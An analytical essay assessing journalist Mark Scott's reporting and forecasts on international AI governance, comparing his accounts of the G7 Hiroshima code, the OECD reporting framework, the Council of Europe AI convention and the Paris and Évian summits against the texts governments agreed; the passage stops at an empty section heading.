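# Mark Scott's analysis of global AI governance forums, from the G7 to the United Nations

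## Who Mark Scott is and which forums he covers

Mark Scott is a technology journalist turned policy researcher who writes about how governments regulate the digital world. Much of his recent work follows the many international bodies that try to set rules for artificial intelligence. A few governments took an interest in AI a decade ago, but the release of ChatGPT in 2022 "set off a tsunami of policy initiatives" by governments, established organisations and ad-hoc coalitions, according to Brookings's *Network architecture for global AI policy*. Scott has covered these efforts as a reporter and newsletter writer, and later as a fellow at a think tank that tries to influence them.

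### Career and declared interests

Mark Scott works at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. According to the Council, he was a foreign correspondent for Bloomberg Businessweek, covering green technology, macroeconomics and European politics, and then spent almost a decade at the New York Times. He was the Times's European technology correspondent, according to the Wilson Center's profile *Mark Scott*. He then became chief technology correspondent at POLITICO, a politics and policy news organisation, where he wrote a newsletter called Digital Bridge. By the summer of 2023, he was regularly writing there about AI rules. In *The Global South's missing voice in AI*, Scott (2023) wrote that voices from poorer countries were "worryingly absent" from the race to regulate the technology.

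While at POLITICO, Scott also held a fellowship at Brown University's Information Futures Lab, where he studied how outside researchers could get access to social media companies' data. That work included advising regulators and policymakers, according to Brown University's profile *Mark Scott*.

On 2 September 2024, Scott joined the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab, which studies disinformation and online platforms, as a senior resident fellow. He compares digital rules across countries, and the Atlantic Council also expects him to help governments write policies that "promote democratic values". At about the same time, he started his own newsletter, Digital Politics, which reached its hundredth edition in June 2026, after 22 months and just under 260,000 words. One edition a month is free and paying subscribers get at least one a week, so much of his commentary is paywalled.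 In February 2025, he also became a part-time contributing editor at Tech Policy Press, a nonprofit publication on technology and democracy, as Hendrix (2025) announced in *Mark Scott Joins Tech Policy Press as Contributing Editor*.

Scott declares several interests arising from his many roles. In *Platform governance*, Scott (2025) disclosed that he sat on an independent board advising the UK's regulator and said that he wrote in a personal capacity. He did not name the board, but it is almost certainly the Online Information Advisory Committee of Ofcom, the British communications regulator, which had appointed him to the committee for three years from 1 May 2025 (Ofcom, 2025). The committee advises on misinformation and disinformation under the Online Safety Act, the British law on illegal content and material harmful to children. In the same newsletter, Scott mentioned a yearlong taskforce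 he had joined on Britain's social media data access rules.

Neither post has much to do with the G7 or the United Nations. They matter when he defends online safety laws, as he did in that edition, but much less when he assesses an AI summit. They also don't seem to have softened his view of the British government, since a year later he wrote that Britain lacked any vision for digital policy.

A less visible problem is that Scott usually keeps his newsletter separate from his think-tank work. In *Looking beyond the AI hype*, he said he was breaking a rule against discussing his day job in the newsletter. The rule spares subscribers a lot of institutional promotion, but it means they may not know when a newsletter topic overlaps with a project he is paid to run.

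He is franker about the limits of his knowledge. In *Digital Politics at 100*, a review of his own mistakes, Scott (2026) wrote, "I have a bias toward Western digital policymaking." He explained that he spends much of his time on the inner workings of Brussels, London and Washington, and had therefore missed a good deal of AI legislation elsewhere. Five months earlier, in *What will happen in tech policy during 2026?*, Scott (2026) had admitted to being "no China expert" before predicting that Beijing would play a leading role in setting internet standards. The prediction may still be right, but his judgements on China deserve less weight than those on Brussels, where he has sources and years of practice.

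### The forums

Scott's work on AI repeatedly covers five forums. They differ in membership, and only one has produced an AI agreement with legal force.

| Forum | Who sits in it | United States | China | Does its output on AI bind anyone? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| G7 | Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the UK and the US; the EU also takes part | Member | Not a member | No. Leaders issue communiqués; the Hiroshima AI Process added a voluntary code for developers |
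| OECD | Mostly wealthy democracies | Member | Not a member | No. The OECD AI Principles are a recommendation to governments |
| Council of Europe | 46 European states; a human rights body separate from the EU | Observer; joined the treaty talks | No role | Yes, for states that ratify the Council of Europe AI convention |
| AI summits | Governments invited by the host, with companies and researchers | Has attended; refused to sign in Paris in 2025 | Has attended; signed in Paris | No. Communiqués and voluntary company pledges |
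| United Nations | All 193 member states | Member; sent a working-level official to the UN Global Dialogue | Member | Not so far. The UN Global Dialogue is a forum for discussion, and the UN scientific panel assesses evidence |

The table omits the European Union's AI Act because it is the domestic law of a bloc, not the product of an international forum, though Scott often measures the forums against it. China is also building its own body, the World AI Cooperation Organization. In July 2026, twenty-nine countries signed the agreement to establish it, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026).

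The one binding text comes from an organisation to which neither the United States nor China belongs. Both take part in the AI summits and the United Nations, which have so far produced statements, pledges and reports on AI. Five forums are too few to prove a rule, but one would expect countries to be less willing to accept binding limits when more of their rivals take part, and the pattern fits that.

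### Codes, communiqués and treaties

Scott often describes an outcome as strong or weak, hard or watered down, and readers can easily misread him if they don't know what kind of document he means.

A voluntary code is a list of practices that companies promise to follow. Governments may write it, as the G7 did with the Hiroshima code, but a company that signs and then ignores it breaks no law. Any pressure to comply comes from publicity, so the OECD launched a framework for monitoring how developers apply the Hiroshima code, as listed in *Digital Trade and Data Governance News*. *Paris AI Summit sees shift in focus to growth over safety* (MLex, 2025) reports that speakers at the summit called the results of such commitments patchy and suggested that legislation might be necessary, though they credited the Hiroshima process with at least standardising the questions that companies answer. Codes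 have one advantage over agreements between states, because firms can join them when their governments would not or could not. Days before the Paris meeting, the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.ai signed the company commitments drawn up at the Seoul summit, alongside the American chipmaker Nvidia.

A communiqué is a joint statement that governments issue at the end of a summit. It records what they were all willing to say in public and normally creates no legal duty. eWeek's *4 Crucial Takeaways from the Paris AI Summit* called the Paris text of February 2025 a "non-binding communiqué" with 61 signatories. China signed it, according to Agence Europe's *AI Summit in Paris leads to an international framework in progress*, but the UK and the US refused, as *Independent Thinking* (2025), a podcast from the London foreign policy institute Chatham House, discussed that week. Governments most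 likely refuse such texts because negotiators at the next meeting start from the agreed language and critics at home quote it. Since signing would have placed no legal duty on the UK or the US, they must have objected to the content or to the other signatories.

A treaty is a written agreement between states under international law, and it binds those that consent to it. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the document's title is irrelevant, so even a communiqué can in principle qualify if the governments meant to bind themselves. In 1978 the International Court of Justice found no rule against treating a joint communiqué as a binding agreement, although it decided that the one before it, issued by the Greek and Turkish prime ministers, did not commit the two countries to bring their dispute to the court. For most modern treaties, a signature only shows that a government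 intends to join, and obliges it in the meantime not to defeat the treaty's purpose. The full obligations begin only once the government has ratified the treaty, which often requires a vote in parliament, and enough states have ratified for it to enter into force. A country that has signed an AI treaty may therefore not yet have to follow its terms.

Scott uses "hard" in two senses, one legal and one political. In June 2025 he reproduced a timeline by Sacha Alanoca and colleagues, researchers at Stanford and Harvard, who had sorted AI measures around the world into soft law, hard law proposed, hard law passed and hard law revoked. Every G7 text on AI is soft law by that classification. A year later, in *G7 Summit Set to Kick Off Amidst Allies' Widening Rift*, Scott (2026) recalled that G7 meetings two years before had produced "relatively hard commitments" on the harms of generative AI. None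 of those was hard in Alanoca's sense. He seems to have meant that they were specific and demanding for texts of their kind, which is a fair political judgement as long as readers do not take "hard" to mean "legally binding".

Scott criticizes weak AI texts, but he does not consider binding agreements inherently better. He wants rules that governments agree with groups outside government. He called the UN's Convention against Cybercrime a worry because, in his view, it put governments in charge of internet questions that companies, engineers and civil society groups used to help settle. He also expects China to promote state control of the internet in the run-up to 2027, when governments will revise the treaty on radio frequencies in Shanghai.

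### Reporting, forecasts and comparison

His writing on the forums falls into three kinds, and each needs a different check.

Scott's reporting is the hardest part of his work to replace, because published agreements record the compromise but not who wanted what, and only someone who talks to the negotiators can find that out. For *Inside global battle for AI* (2024), by Scott, Volpicelli, Chatterjee and colleagues, six POLITICO journalists reconstructed the competing attempts to set a global standard in the autumn of 2023. The article describes Věra Jourová, then a senior EU official, getting off a 16-hour flight to Japan a month before the Bletchley summit. Scott also goes to the meetings. At the end of May 2023 he was in Luleå, Sweden, for talks between American and European officials on trade and technology, and he read from his notes in an interview afterwards, Tech Policy Press' *A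 recap of the US-EU Trade and Technology Council meeting*.

The weakness of such work is that diplomats often talk only anonymously and have their own reasons for talking. An official who calls a rival's demands extreme may be trying to influence the negotiation. Sometimes readers can verify very little. In a later article, *The EU and US Can't Agree on Tech — or Trust*, Scott (2026) described a European government that had tried a foreign company's open-source AI model and found biases it had not anticipated. He named neither the government nor the model because he heard the story at a workshop under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants use what they hear but not reveal who said it. Scott disclosed that he had run the workshop himself. The anecdote may well be true, but nobody who wasn't there can check it. Readers can partly check reports about the forums by comparing a reported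 demand with the text that governments finally agreed. If the demand is missing, however, it may have been dropped during the negotiation or never made.

Forecasts are easier to test, provided they name an event and a date. In June 2025, Scott expected the EU to fine the social network X by September under the EU's platform law, the Digital Services Act. The EU imposed a fine of about $130 million in December, so he was right about the event but about three months off on the timing. Anyone can check this without knowing his sources. His preview of the 2026 G7 summit in Évian, in the French Alps, is nearly as testable. Scott reported an expectation that any references to AI governance would be "watered down" from earlier G7 commitments, and readers can compare the texts. Other predictions are much harder to test. For example, his January list included a prediction that China's rise as a provider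 of internet standards would "come into its own", which no single event in 2026 could settle.

A correct forecast also wouldn't prove that Scott's explanation was right. He linked the weak text he expected in Évian to American opposition to multilateral agreements, but a weak text could also result from the French host's preference for talking about investment. Scott's review of his own errors can't replace an independent score because he chose which errors to include. Only one of the five subjects he revisited was AI regulation, and he did not review his summit previews.

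When Scott compares countries or forums to find a trend, the result depends most on which ones he includes and whether he counts voluntary measures. On the closing day of the Paris summit, Scott (2025) concluded in *AI Summit emphasizes innovation and competition over trust and safety* that competition had become "the North Star" for lawmakers worldwide. He had good evidence for Washington and Brussels, but "worldwide" was a broader claim. By June 2026 he had qualified it, writing after he looked at Brazil, Japan and Singapore that a purely Western frame was no longer enough. He added that he had still left out India and parts of Africa. He also granted that critics might call some of the new measures voluntary guidelines rather than rules ("Fair point").

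Scott often combines reporting, comparison and prediction in one article. In his preview of the Évian summit, which was under a thousand words, he reported that Emmanuel Macron had personally invited OpenAI's chief executive, compared the AI strategies that the US, the EU and Canada had published within three days of each other, and predicted the summit's tone. The invitation is a matter of record. The comparison would look different if it included Japan or India, and the prediction could be checked within five days.

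## Reporting from the negotiations, checked against the agreed texts

In Scott's reporting on the 2023 AI negotiations, the main dispute was between the EU, which wanted binding law, and the United States, which preferred promises from companies. Readers can check this account against two texts that governments later agreed on, the G7's code of conduct for AI developers and the Council of Europe AI convention.

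### Luleå, May 2023

The Luleå meeting was the fourth ministerial session of the US-EU Trade and Technology Council, a forum for settling transatlantic disputes. For more than a year, the council's AI work had been technical, with shared measurements, working groups and a list of 65 terms to define, and in Scott's view it interested almost nobody. After ChatGPT arrived, he told Tech Policy Press, politicians wanted to do something about generative AI "or to be seen to be doing something".

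Over lunch on the last day, Margrethe Vestager, the European Commission's digital chief, handed the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, a two-page draft for a voluntary code of conduct. Vestager told Scott that the Commission had written it alone, though she had an interest in the credit. The two sides hoped to turn the draft into a joint code and present it to the G7 that autumn. Scott doubted that they could agree on anything "beyond platitudes", because Europe was about to pass a law and Congress was not.

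He also said that China was "in the room but not". By his account, American officials wanted joint work on 6G and semiconductors in order to keep China out, and hoped the Europeans would become more hawkish. The Commission preferred not to mention China and tried to nudge the Americans towards European-style regulation. His examples came from telecoms, chips, digital identity and disinformation. He attributed the sudden interest in an AI code to ChatGPT and a worried public. The interview is therefore decent evidence that China influenced the meeting as a whole, but much weaker evidence that it influenced the AI draft.

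### Kyoto, October 2023

Five months later, G7 officials met for three days in Kyoto to work on standards for generative AI. Scott, Volpicelli and colleagues report that the EU and the US promoted competing approaches there. Věra Jourová, a few weeks into her role as the EU's top technology envoy, promoted the draft AI Act, which would ban uses such as social scoring, the algorithmic rating of citizens, and let the EU fine companies heavily. Nathaniel Fick, a former technology executive who was Joe Biden's top digital diplomat, proposed no bans and wanted to rely on voluntary commitments and existing domestic laws.

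Both envoys spoke on the record, and neither attacked the other in the remarks quoted here. Jourová said generative AI had "invaded our lives so quickly" that governments needed something fast. Fick said the codes and principles under discussion would "become the basis for action".

The attacks come from unnamed sources. One person who met Jourová said she had come to convince them that Europe's rules were "the only game in town". An official from a G7 country said she dismissed the American proposal for its lack of binding legislation. Two people who met Fick said he criticised the EU's law for overburdening business. A Western diplomat summed up the American message: "Washington wasn't going to let Brussels get its way." These are at most five people, and fewer if one source appears under two descriptions. Readers also cannot tell which governments the officials worked for. An American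 official would have had different reasons for calling the European pitch overbearing than an official from Japan, which was hosting the talks.

The two policy positions are well sourced and match what both governments were saying in public. The reports of hostility between the envoys rely on anonymous accounts.

### The code of 30 October

By the end of the month, the G7 (2023) leaders had welcomed a set of guiding principles and a code of conduct, and called on developers to commit to the code. Fick seemed at first sight to have won, because the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* describes itself as "voluntary guidance" and contains no fines.

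The G7 code of conduct lists eleven actions. The first and most detailed is for developers to test their systems before and after release, using outside testers as well as their own. The tests should cover dangers such as help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, offensive hacking, interference with critical infrastructure, models that copy themselves or train other models, discrimination and disinformation. After release, developers should watch for misuse and give outsiders a way to report flaws. They should publish a report on the abilities, limits and test results of every significant new release. They should also share information about incidents, publish their risk policies and protect their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from thieves and disloyal staff. The other actions cover watermarks and other ways to identify AI-generated content,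 safety research, work on problems such as climate change, technical standards, and safeguards for personal data and copyright.

The voluntary code has no legal force and creates no regulator, deadline or penalty. Many of the actions apply only "as appropriate" or "where technically feasible", and the developer decides when that is. The code sets no level of risk at which development must stop. It does call some systems unacceptable, including those that facilitate terrorism or pose substantial risks to safety, which resembles the AI Act's list of banned uses. But it doesn't define "substantial", so a company can conclude that its own products don't pose such risks.

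The wording shows traces of both camps. Much of the first action repeats, in places almost word for word, the commitments that the White House had obtained from American AI companies in July 2023. Both texts list weapons, hacking, control of physical systems and self-copying models, and both add that hacking abilities could have "useful defensive applications". The European traces are fainter. The repeated phrase "placement on the market" is a term used in EU product law, and the passage on unacceptable systems probably also reflects EU influence.

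The code was still not an American victory, because Brussels could accept it without changing its law and Washington could accept it without asking Congress for a new one. The Commission had itself proposed a voluntary code in Luleå. In the text, the G7 asks companies to follow the eleven actions only while governments develop "more enduring and/or detailed" rules, and the AI Act was such a set of rules. Another clause lets jurisdictions "take their own unique approaches" to implementation, and in December the G7 (2023) digital ministers repeated that policy instruments "may vary across G7 members".

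Scott's doubts in Luleå were partly right. The two sides did agree on a code, and it includes at least one concrete instruction, to guard model weights against insiders. But they did not settle whether companies should face legal duties.

### How companies report to the OECD

The December statement also promised tools to monitor whether companies follow the code. The G7 gave the job to the OECD, which tried out a questionnaire in the summer of 2024 and launched it on 7 February 2025, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. The procedure, as the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* and an independent review by Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, describe it, runs as follows:

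1. An organisation checks that it is eligible. It must be based in an OECD country, a member of the Global Partnership on AI (an intergovernmental group linked to the OECD) or another jurisdiction that has adopted the OECD AI Principles. China is none of these.
2. It answers every question. The first version had 39, in seven sections that ran from identifying risks to advancing human and global interests.
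3. It attests that the answers are accurate to the best of its knowledge.
4. OECD staff check that the organisation is eligible, that no answer is missing and that the links work. They do not check whether the answers are true.
5. The OECD publishes the report in full. If the organisation has also committed to the code, the OECD lists it under the Hiroshima process's brand, which it says is neither an endorsement nor a certificate of compliance.
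6. The organisation reports again within twelve months. If it doesn't, or if someone finds that its conduct contradicts its report, the OECD may remove it from the brand's list.

The last step is the only sanction, and it depends on a journalist, researcher or whistleblower first finding the contradiction, because the OECD does not investigate.

In May 2026, the OECD (2026) launched a second version, with separate questions for those who build models, those who build applications and those who only use them. It also covers newer systems such as AI agents. More than 50 organisations pledged to complete it.

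By 30 November 2026, 44 organisations had filed 60 reports, 35 of them that year, on the public list kept by the OECD. The 44 include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, as well as a Korean preparatory school and several small consultancies. Only about twenty of those that made the May pledge had a 2026 report on the list. Nine organisations that reported in 2025, including SoftBank and Amazon, had gone more than a year without filing again, though Amazon was only a month late. Neither Meta nor the French developer Mistral has filed, though both sat on the task force that advised on the framework's design, according to the OECD's *The G7 Hiroshima AI Process*. Because the scheme is voluntary, the only possible response is to point this out.

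The reports show how companies describe their own procedures, but they are poor evidence of how well those procedures work. Bogen and colleagues read the first 24, which ranged from 9 to 60 pages. The reports were difficult to compare because thirteen described company-wide practices, one concentrated on specific models, and ten mixed the two. Most did not clearly separate what a company already did from what it planned. Companies described their red teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave, but rarely gave error rates or other results. These shortcomings came partly from the questions, many of which asked whether a company did something but not how. Developers under the most public scrutiny sometimes gave less detail than smaller firms and linked to their own policy documents instead.

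A ranking would put some pressure on companies with weaker reports, but participants strongly object to one. They argue that it would punish honesty and deter others from joining, according to the OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting*. They have a point, since a company that admits to a failed test would look worse than one that never mentions testing. But companies that don't want to be ranked would be likely to make this argument anyway.

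Several participants said that the exercise had improved coordination between their technical, legal and executive teams. Hersey (2025), in *A hint of an AI ‘Brussels effect’*, noticed that companies emphasised the influence of EU legislation on how they govern AI. If the companies are right about their motives, Jourová's law has been shaping their conduct while they report under the kind of voluntary scheme that Fick wanted.

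### The Council of Europe AI convention

A search found no article by Scott on the convention, so the evidence on those talks comes from others. Hoxtell (2025) gives the fullest account, in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, drawing on interviews as well as documents. The talks involved many of the same governments in the same period, but they produced a treaty, which makes them a harder test of the reported split than another voluntary code would be.

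All 46 members of the Council of Europe had a vote. Global Partners Digital (2024), a civil society group that attended, names eleven states that joined as observers, including five from Latin America and none from Africa. In practice, the European Commission and the United States dominated the talks. The Commission slowed them until EU governments gave it a mandate in November 2022, because it did not want a treaty that conflicted with the unfinished AI Act. Serious bargaining began only in the spring of 2023, around the time of the Luleå meeting.

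The Biden administration wanted a binding treaty, both to help democracies agree on how governments should use AI and to compete with China. But it did not want the treaty to regulate companies before Congress had decided whether to, and it pressed for rules that covered only public authorities. Canada, Japan and the UK supported it in asking for flexibility over private companies. By January 2024 the EU was preparing to resist the exemption for companies, according to a Euractiv headline listed in *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024). That document is from the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), an advocacy group that campaigned for a stronger text.

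The EU's resistance was limited. Hoxtell found that Germany, France and many other EU members, along with the Commission, cared more about attracting signatories than about an ambitious text. They could accept a weaker treaty because the AI Act would apply to companies in Europe whatever the treaty required. Civil society groups such as Access Now could not, because they wanted enforceable rights in countries without an AI Act. They had also lost influence over the wording in January 2023, when the United States managed to exclude civil society organisations from the drafting, according to Euractiv reporting cited by the German project reframe[Tech].

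Article 3 of the convention contains the compromise. Each state must apply the treaty to its public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. It must also address the risks from all other companies, either by applying the treaty's obligations directly or by taking "other appropriate measures". A state declares its choice when it joins. Hoxtell concludes that the treaty in effect exempts most private activity and will probably be less effective as a result.

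The same article does not require states to apply the treaty to activities that protect national security, although these must still respect international law, and it excludes national defence entirely. The EU's AI Act also excludes systems used solely for military, defence or national security purposes, so these exemptions should not be counted as another American win over Europe.

The Council of Europe adopted the convention in May 2024 and opened it for signature that September. The EU, the UK and the United States were among the first to sign, as *Western Powers Sign AI Treaty* reported, and Canada and Japan followed in February 2025. All four governments that had pressed for flexibility signed, which suggests that the EU got the broad participation it had made concessions to secure.

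The convention needs five ratifications, including at least three by Council of Europe members, to enter into force. The Council's Treaty Office publishes the current count. In November 2025, Hoxtell still considered it an open question whether countries outside Europe would ratify, and thought the treaty's value would depend on it. The United States looks unlikely to ratify under an administration that refused to sign even the non-binding Paris communiqué.

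The treaty shows that the dispute reported from Kyoto was more complicated than a choice between binding and voluntary rules. The European side had drafted a voluntary code in Luleå, and the American side, supposedly opposed to binding rules, negotiated and signed a binding treaty. The Biden administration consistently avoided an international duty to regulate American companies, and Europe did not insist on one because it was already writing its own rules.

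### Whether the reporting exaggerated the conflict

Asked whether either side had bullied the other in Luleå, Scott said that would be "the better story", but that he had seen a lot of mutual respect among the mid-career officials who did the detailed work. He said those officials had earlier agreed on export controls against Russia very quickly because they knew each other.

The Kyoto account reads quite differently, with its "rival pitch", "dueling meetings" and "counteroffensive". Relations may have worsened over the summer, but a simpler explanation is that the account follows two envoys whose job was to promote their governments' positions, and envoys tend to sound further apart than drafters. Governments can compete like this and still reach an agreement a few weeks later, but someone who read only the Kyoto scenes would probably not have expected one.

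The best reply is that both compromises concern the issues on which the journalists reported disagreement. The G7 code leaves implementation to each jurisdiction, and the convention lets each state decide how to deal with private companies. Negotiators would have had little need for either clause if Washington and Brussels had broadly agreed. The American position also outlasted the Biden administration. Herrero (2026) reported in *US refuses to budge on environmental impact of tech* that in May 2026, shortly before the G7 summit in Évian, French officials said the United States was unwilling to discuss regulating "industry players".

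This reply confirms the reporting on what each side wanted, though an attentive reader could have guessed that from the state of legislation in Brussels and Washington. It does not support the claims about how the envoys behaved, because a friendly negotiation could have produced the same clauses as a bitter one. Hoxtell's interviews help a little, since they also identify the treatment of companies as a main sticking point, and a research institute has less reason than a newspaper to exaggerate a conflict. But they concern a different negotiation, Hoxtell does not name the interviewees either, and one of the sources cited on that point is a 2024 article by Volpicelli, Scott's co-author on the Kyoto investigation.

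## His summit forecasts, compared with what happened

Scott published two sets of summit forecasts that readers can check against events, one about a week before the Paris AI summit of February 2025 and the other three days before the G7 met in Évian in June 2026. Both times he was good at predicting what the host wanted and roughly what the final text would look like, but worse at predicting what the other governments would do.

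### From Bletchley Park to Paris

Before the Paris summit, Scott's *What you need to know about France's AI Action Summit* described the AI summits as moving steadily away from safety. Bletchley Park, in November 2023, had been entirely about safety. Seoul, in May 2024, added "inclusivity" and "innovation". He said Paris would concentrate on innovation and called it "a roadshow for Macron to drum up foreign direct investment". He thought the British might have emphasized safety too much at Bletchley, but he gave them credit for getting China to attend.

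He is roughly right about Bletchley. The US, China, 26 other countries and the EU signed a declaration there that mentions bias and privacy but is mostly about the dangers of the most capable models.

Scott described the Seoul summit's agenda accurately but left out an important safety promise. The leaders' Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI describes safety, innovation and inclusivity as "inter-related goals", so he correctly named innovation and inclusivity as the additions to the agenda. But sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google and China's Zhipu AI, also promised in Seoul to define levels of risk they considered intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those levels. The Hiroshima code has no such limit. The Seoul promise was the strictest of the summit series up to then, so the shift from safety to commerce was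 less steady than Scott suggested.

Scott said Paris worried less about runaway AI than about a few firms controlling the infrastructure, which was why French officials talked about "public interest AI", meaning open-source and more decentralised development. France's AI envoy, Anne Bouverot, gave a simpler reason for dropping "safety" from the summit's name. In remarks quoted by Tech Policy Press, she said that a focus on risks tends to "prevent people from being on the front foot", and that after two summits the organisers wanted to show they were "not just meeting to meet". *France's AI Action Summit*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, took the replacement word, "action", to mean AI adoption.

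### How the Paris forecasts turned out

| Scott's prediction | Outcome | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| France would push AI safety aside | The final text mentioned safety among many other aims; access, jobs and the environment got more attention | Right |
| The summit would serve French investment | Macron announced €109 billion in investment pledges | Right |
| The communiqué would cover openness, human rights, market concentration and the environment | It covered all four | Right |
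| The communiqué "won't be worth much" | 61 signatories, no legal duties, no US or UK | Right about legal force; otherwise too vague to score |
| India would probably host next, in early 2026 | New Delhi hosted in February 2026 | Right |
| Governments would put further oversight on hold in 2025, even in the EU and South Korea | The EU proposed a delay in 2025 and adopted it in 2026; South Korea's law took effect on time, without fines at first | Mostly right |

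Several of these forecasts were easy to make, because France had already renamed the summit, India was co-hosting it, and Scott said he was working from French officials' public statements. The €109 billion was mostly private money, with large sums from the United Arab Emirates and the Canadian investor Brookfield, so "foreign direct investment" was a good description. It is uncertain how much of that money the investors will spend.

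The forecast about oversight was bolder, because the EU and South Korea had both recently passed comprehensive AI laws. It began to come true within days. On the summit's closing day, Scott reported that Macron had told attendees Europe would "simplify" its approach. By June, the EU had dropped a proposed directive on liability for harm caused by AI and was considering postponing parts of the AI Act, according to *The G7 Summit Missed an Opportunity for Progress on Global AI Governance* (Shamir and Khullar, 2025). The European Commission formally proposed the postponement in November.

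The delay concerns "high-risk" systems, such as those that employers use to screen job applicants or banks use to judge borrowers. The Act requires their makers to manage risks, keep records and make human oversight possible. Most of these duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. The amendment that postponed them came into force on 27 July, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They now start on 2 December 2027, or on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules.

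The EU postponed only part of the law. Its bans on practices such as social scoring took effect on 2 February 2025, about when Scott was writing, and duties for the makers of general-purpose models followed that August. The EU postponed the duties attached to high-risk uses, which are legal and separate from the short list of banned practices. Scott blurred this distinction on the closing day in Paris when he wrote that the Act "bans specific 'high-risk' uses".

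South Korea's law took effect on schedule in January 2026, but the government promised not to impose fines for at least a year. Oversight therefore grew in both South Korea and Europe, but more slowly than lawmakers had planned. Scott's phrase "on the back burner" fits the European law's high-risk rules well but describes the rest of that law rather poorly.

### The refusals he didn't foresee

Scott discussed at length what the communiqué would contain, but not who would sign it. The main news of the summit turned out to be that the US and the UK did not sign, although both had signed at Bletchley and Seoul and the UK had started the summit series.

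Britain and the United States had different reasons for refusing. A British government spokesperson said the text was too vague about how governance would work in practice and paid too little attention to national security, according to *World Powers Move to Lighten AI Regulation*. The American vice-president, JD Vance, criticised Europe's "excessive regulation" and warned against cooperating with China. His speech was not a formal explanation of the American refusal, but it made the reasons clear. The two positions are close to opposites, since the British thought the text did too little and the Americans objected to regulation itself.

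The British explanation is consistent with the government renaming its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute within days of the summit. The government may also have wanted to stay close to the new administration in Washington, though a spokesperson would not say so publicly.

The American refusal was foreseeable. Donald Trump had already revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI safety, and Scott had written in January about how Brussels would respond to the new administration. The British refusal would have been much harder to predict. The two refusals also complicate his view that the communiqué wouldn't be worth much, because both governments cared enough about it to accept the embarrassment of refusing.

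### Did the turn from safety bring more countries in?

Scott mostly treats the change of subject as a loss. He wrote that in Paris, ideas such as governance and sustainability had been "quickly overshadowed" by the need to boost France's economy. One argument against his view is that the narrow focus on safety had kept the meetings small. A government without an advanced AI company has little to add to a discussion of catastrophic risks from models it doesn't build, but it has a lot to say about who gets access to computing power or whether the models work in its languages.

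The signatures fit this view. Twenty-eight countries and the EU signed at Bletchley, but only ten countries and the EU signed the leaders' declaration in Seoul. Paris had 61 signatories, and leaders from nearly 100 countries attended (Jackson, 2025, *4 Takeaways from the Paris AI Summit*). In New Delhi, where the official theme was AI's "impact", more than 80 countries endorsed the declaration, including China and, this time, the US and the UK. Scott should count this as progress, since he complained in 2023 that poorer countries were missing from the debate.

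However, the numbers are weaker evidence than they look because the host decides whom to invite. The British deliberately kept Bletchley small, and a larger safety summit might have attracted many signatures too. AI also became far more important to most governments between 2023 and 2026, regardless of what the summits were about.

Governments were also more willing to sign texts that required less of them. Only 26 of about 60 countries agreed to the statement France offered alongside the main communiqué, which covered fully autonomous weapons and human oversight in warfare. The New Delhi declaration relied on voluntary initiatives and contained no concrete commitments to limit what companies build. The day before its release, Michael Kratsios, the head of the American delegation, told the summit that his government totally rejected global governance of AI. The US still endorsed the declaration,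 so it evidently did not consider anything in it to be global governance.

The turn to adoption probably helped bring in more countries, and very likely helped bring the Americans back, but partly by removing terms they might have refused to sign. Scott's critics would have a stronger case if a later summit used the wider membership to agree on something difficult.

### Évian, June 2026

By the time of the Évian summit, Scott expected much the same from the G7. In his article of 12 June, he made three predictions that can be checked against the summit's outcome.

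| Scott's prediction | Outcome | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The summit would probably focus on AI's economic benefits | The session on AI was largely about security, standards and access to American models | Mostly wrong |
| G7 leaders would water down references to AI governance | The main agreed text was one paragraph in a statement on economic growth | Right about the text, compared with 2023 |
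| French officials would paper over the allies' differences on AI | The allies showed unity at the lunch, but Macron criticised Washington in public | Mostly right |

In a paragraph of the G7's *Leaders' statement for a more balanced durable resilient growth* (2026), the leaders ask their finance ministers and central bank governors to "further discuss" the opportunities and risks of AI, including for productivity and jobs. They ask the G7's cyber expert group to share more information and identify best practices "as appropriate", and they encourage cybersecurity agencies to talk to each other. They don't mention the Hiroshima AI Process, and they ask AI developers only to take part in the discussions.

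The G7 published nine joint statements, and one of the others, on children's safety online, also dealt with AI. It highlighted chatbots and AI-generated images of child abuse, according to *Six takeaways from the G7 summit in Évian* (Bertuzzi, Liboreiro and Vakulina, 2026). Governments and their guests broadly agreed that companies should design services with children's safety in mind.

Bitter (2026) argued in *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* that the substance of the Évian summit's digital commitments made up for their low number. Digital matters accounted for 47% of all commitments at the 2025 summit in Kananaskis, Canada, and a smaller share at Évian. Bitter's best evidence is a promise to work on "common standards in assessments methodologies" for AI models and algorithmic systems. That would be a real governance commitment, but the phrase isn't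 in the growth statement and Bitter doesn't name the document it comes from. The reference to algorithmic systems suggests that it comes from the statement on children, in which case the promise is probably much narrower than it sounds.

### Were the earlier commitments "relatively hard"?

Whether the G7 watered anything down depends on the baseline. Scott's was the G7 of two years earlier, when the leaders met in Apulia, Italy. They mostly followed up existing work there, for example by planning a brand for companies that report on the Hiroshima code, which was voluntary and by then eight months old.

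His comparison still holds if "hard" means specific. In the code, the governments ask developers to do particular things, such as having outsiders test their models, whereas in the Évian paragraph they ask officials to keep talking. The word "commitments" fits less well, because the governments did not commit to regulating anyone in either case.

Évian looks less like a retreat, though, when compared with the previous year's summit in Kananaskis, Canada, where most of the dilution that Scott predicted for Évian had already happened. The leaders' AI statement in Kananaskis was mainly about prosperity, growth and competitiveness, and Shamir and Khullar complained that the governance of leading models was "mostly absent" from the discussions. At Évian, the leaders at least asked officials to examine what frontier models might do to banks and cybersecurity.

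### The order to Anthropic

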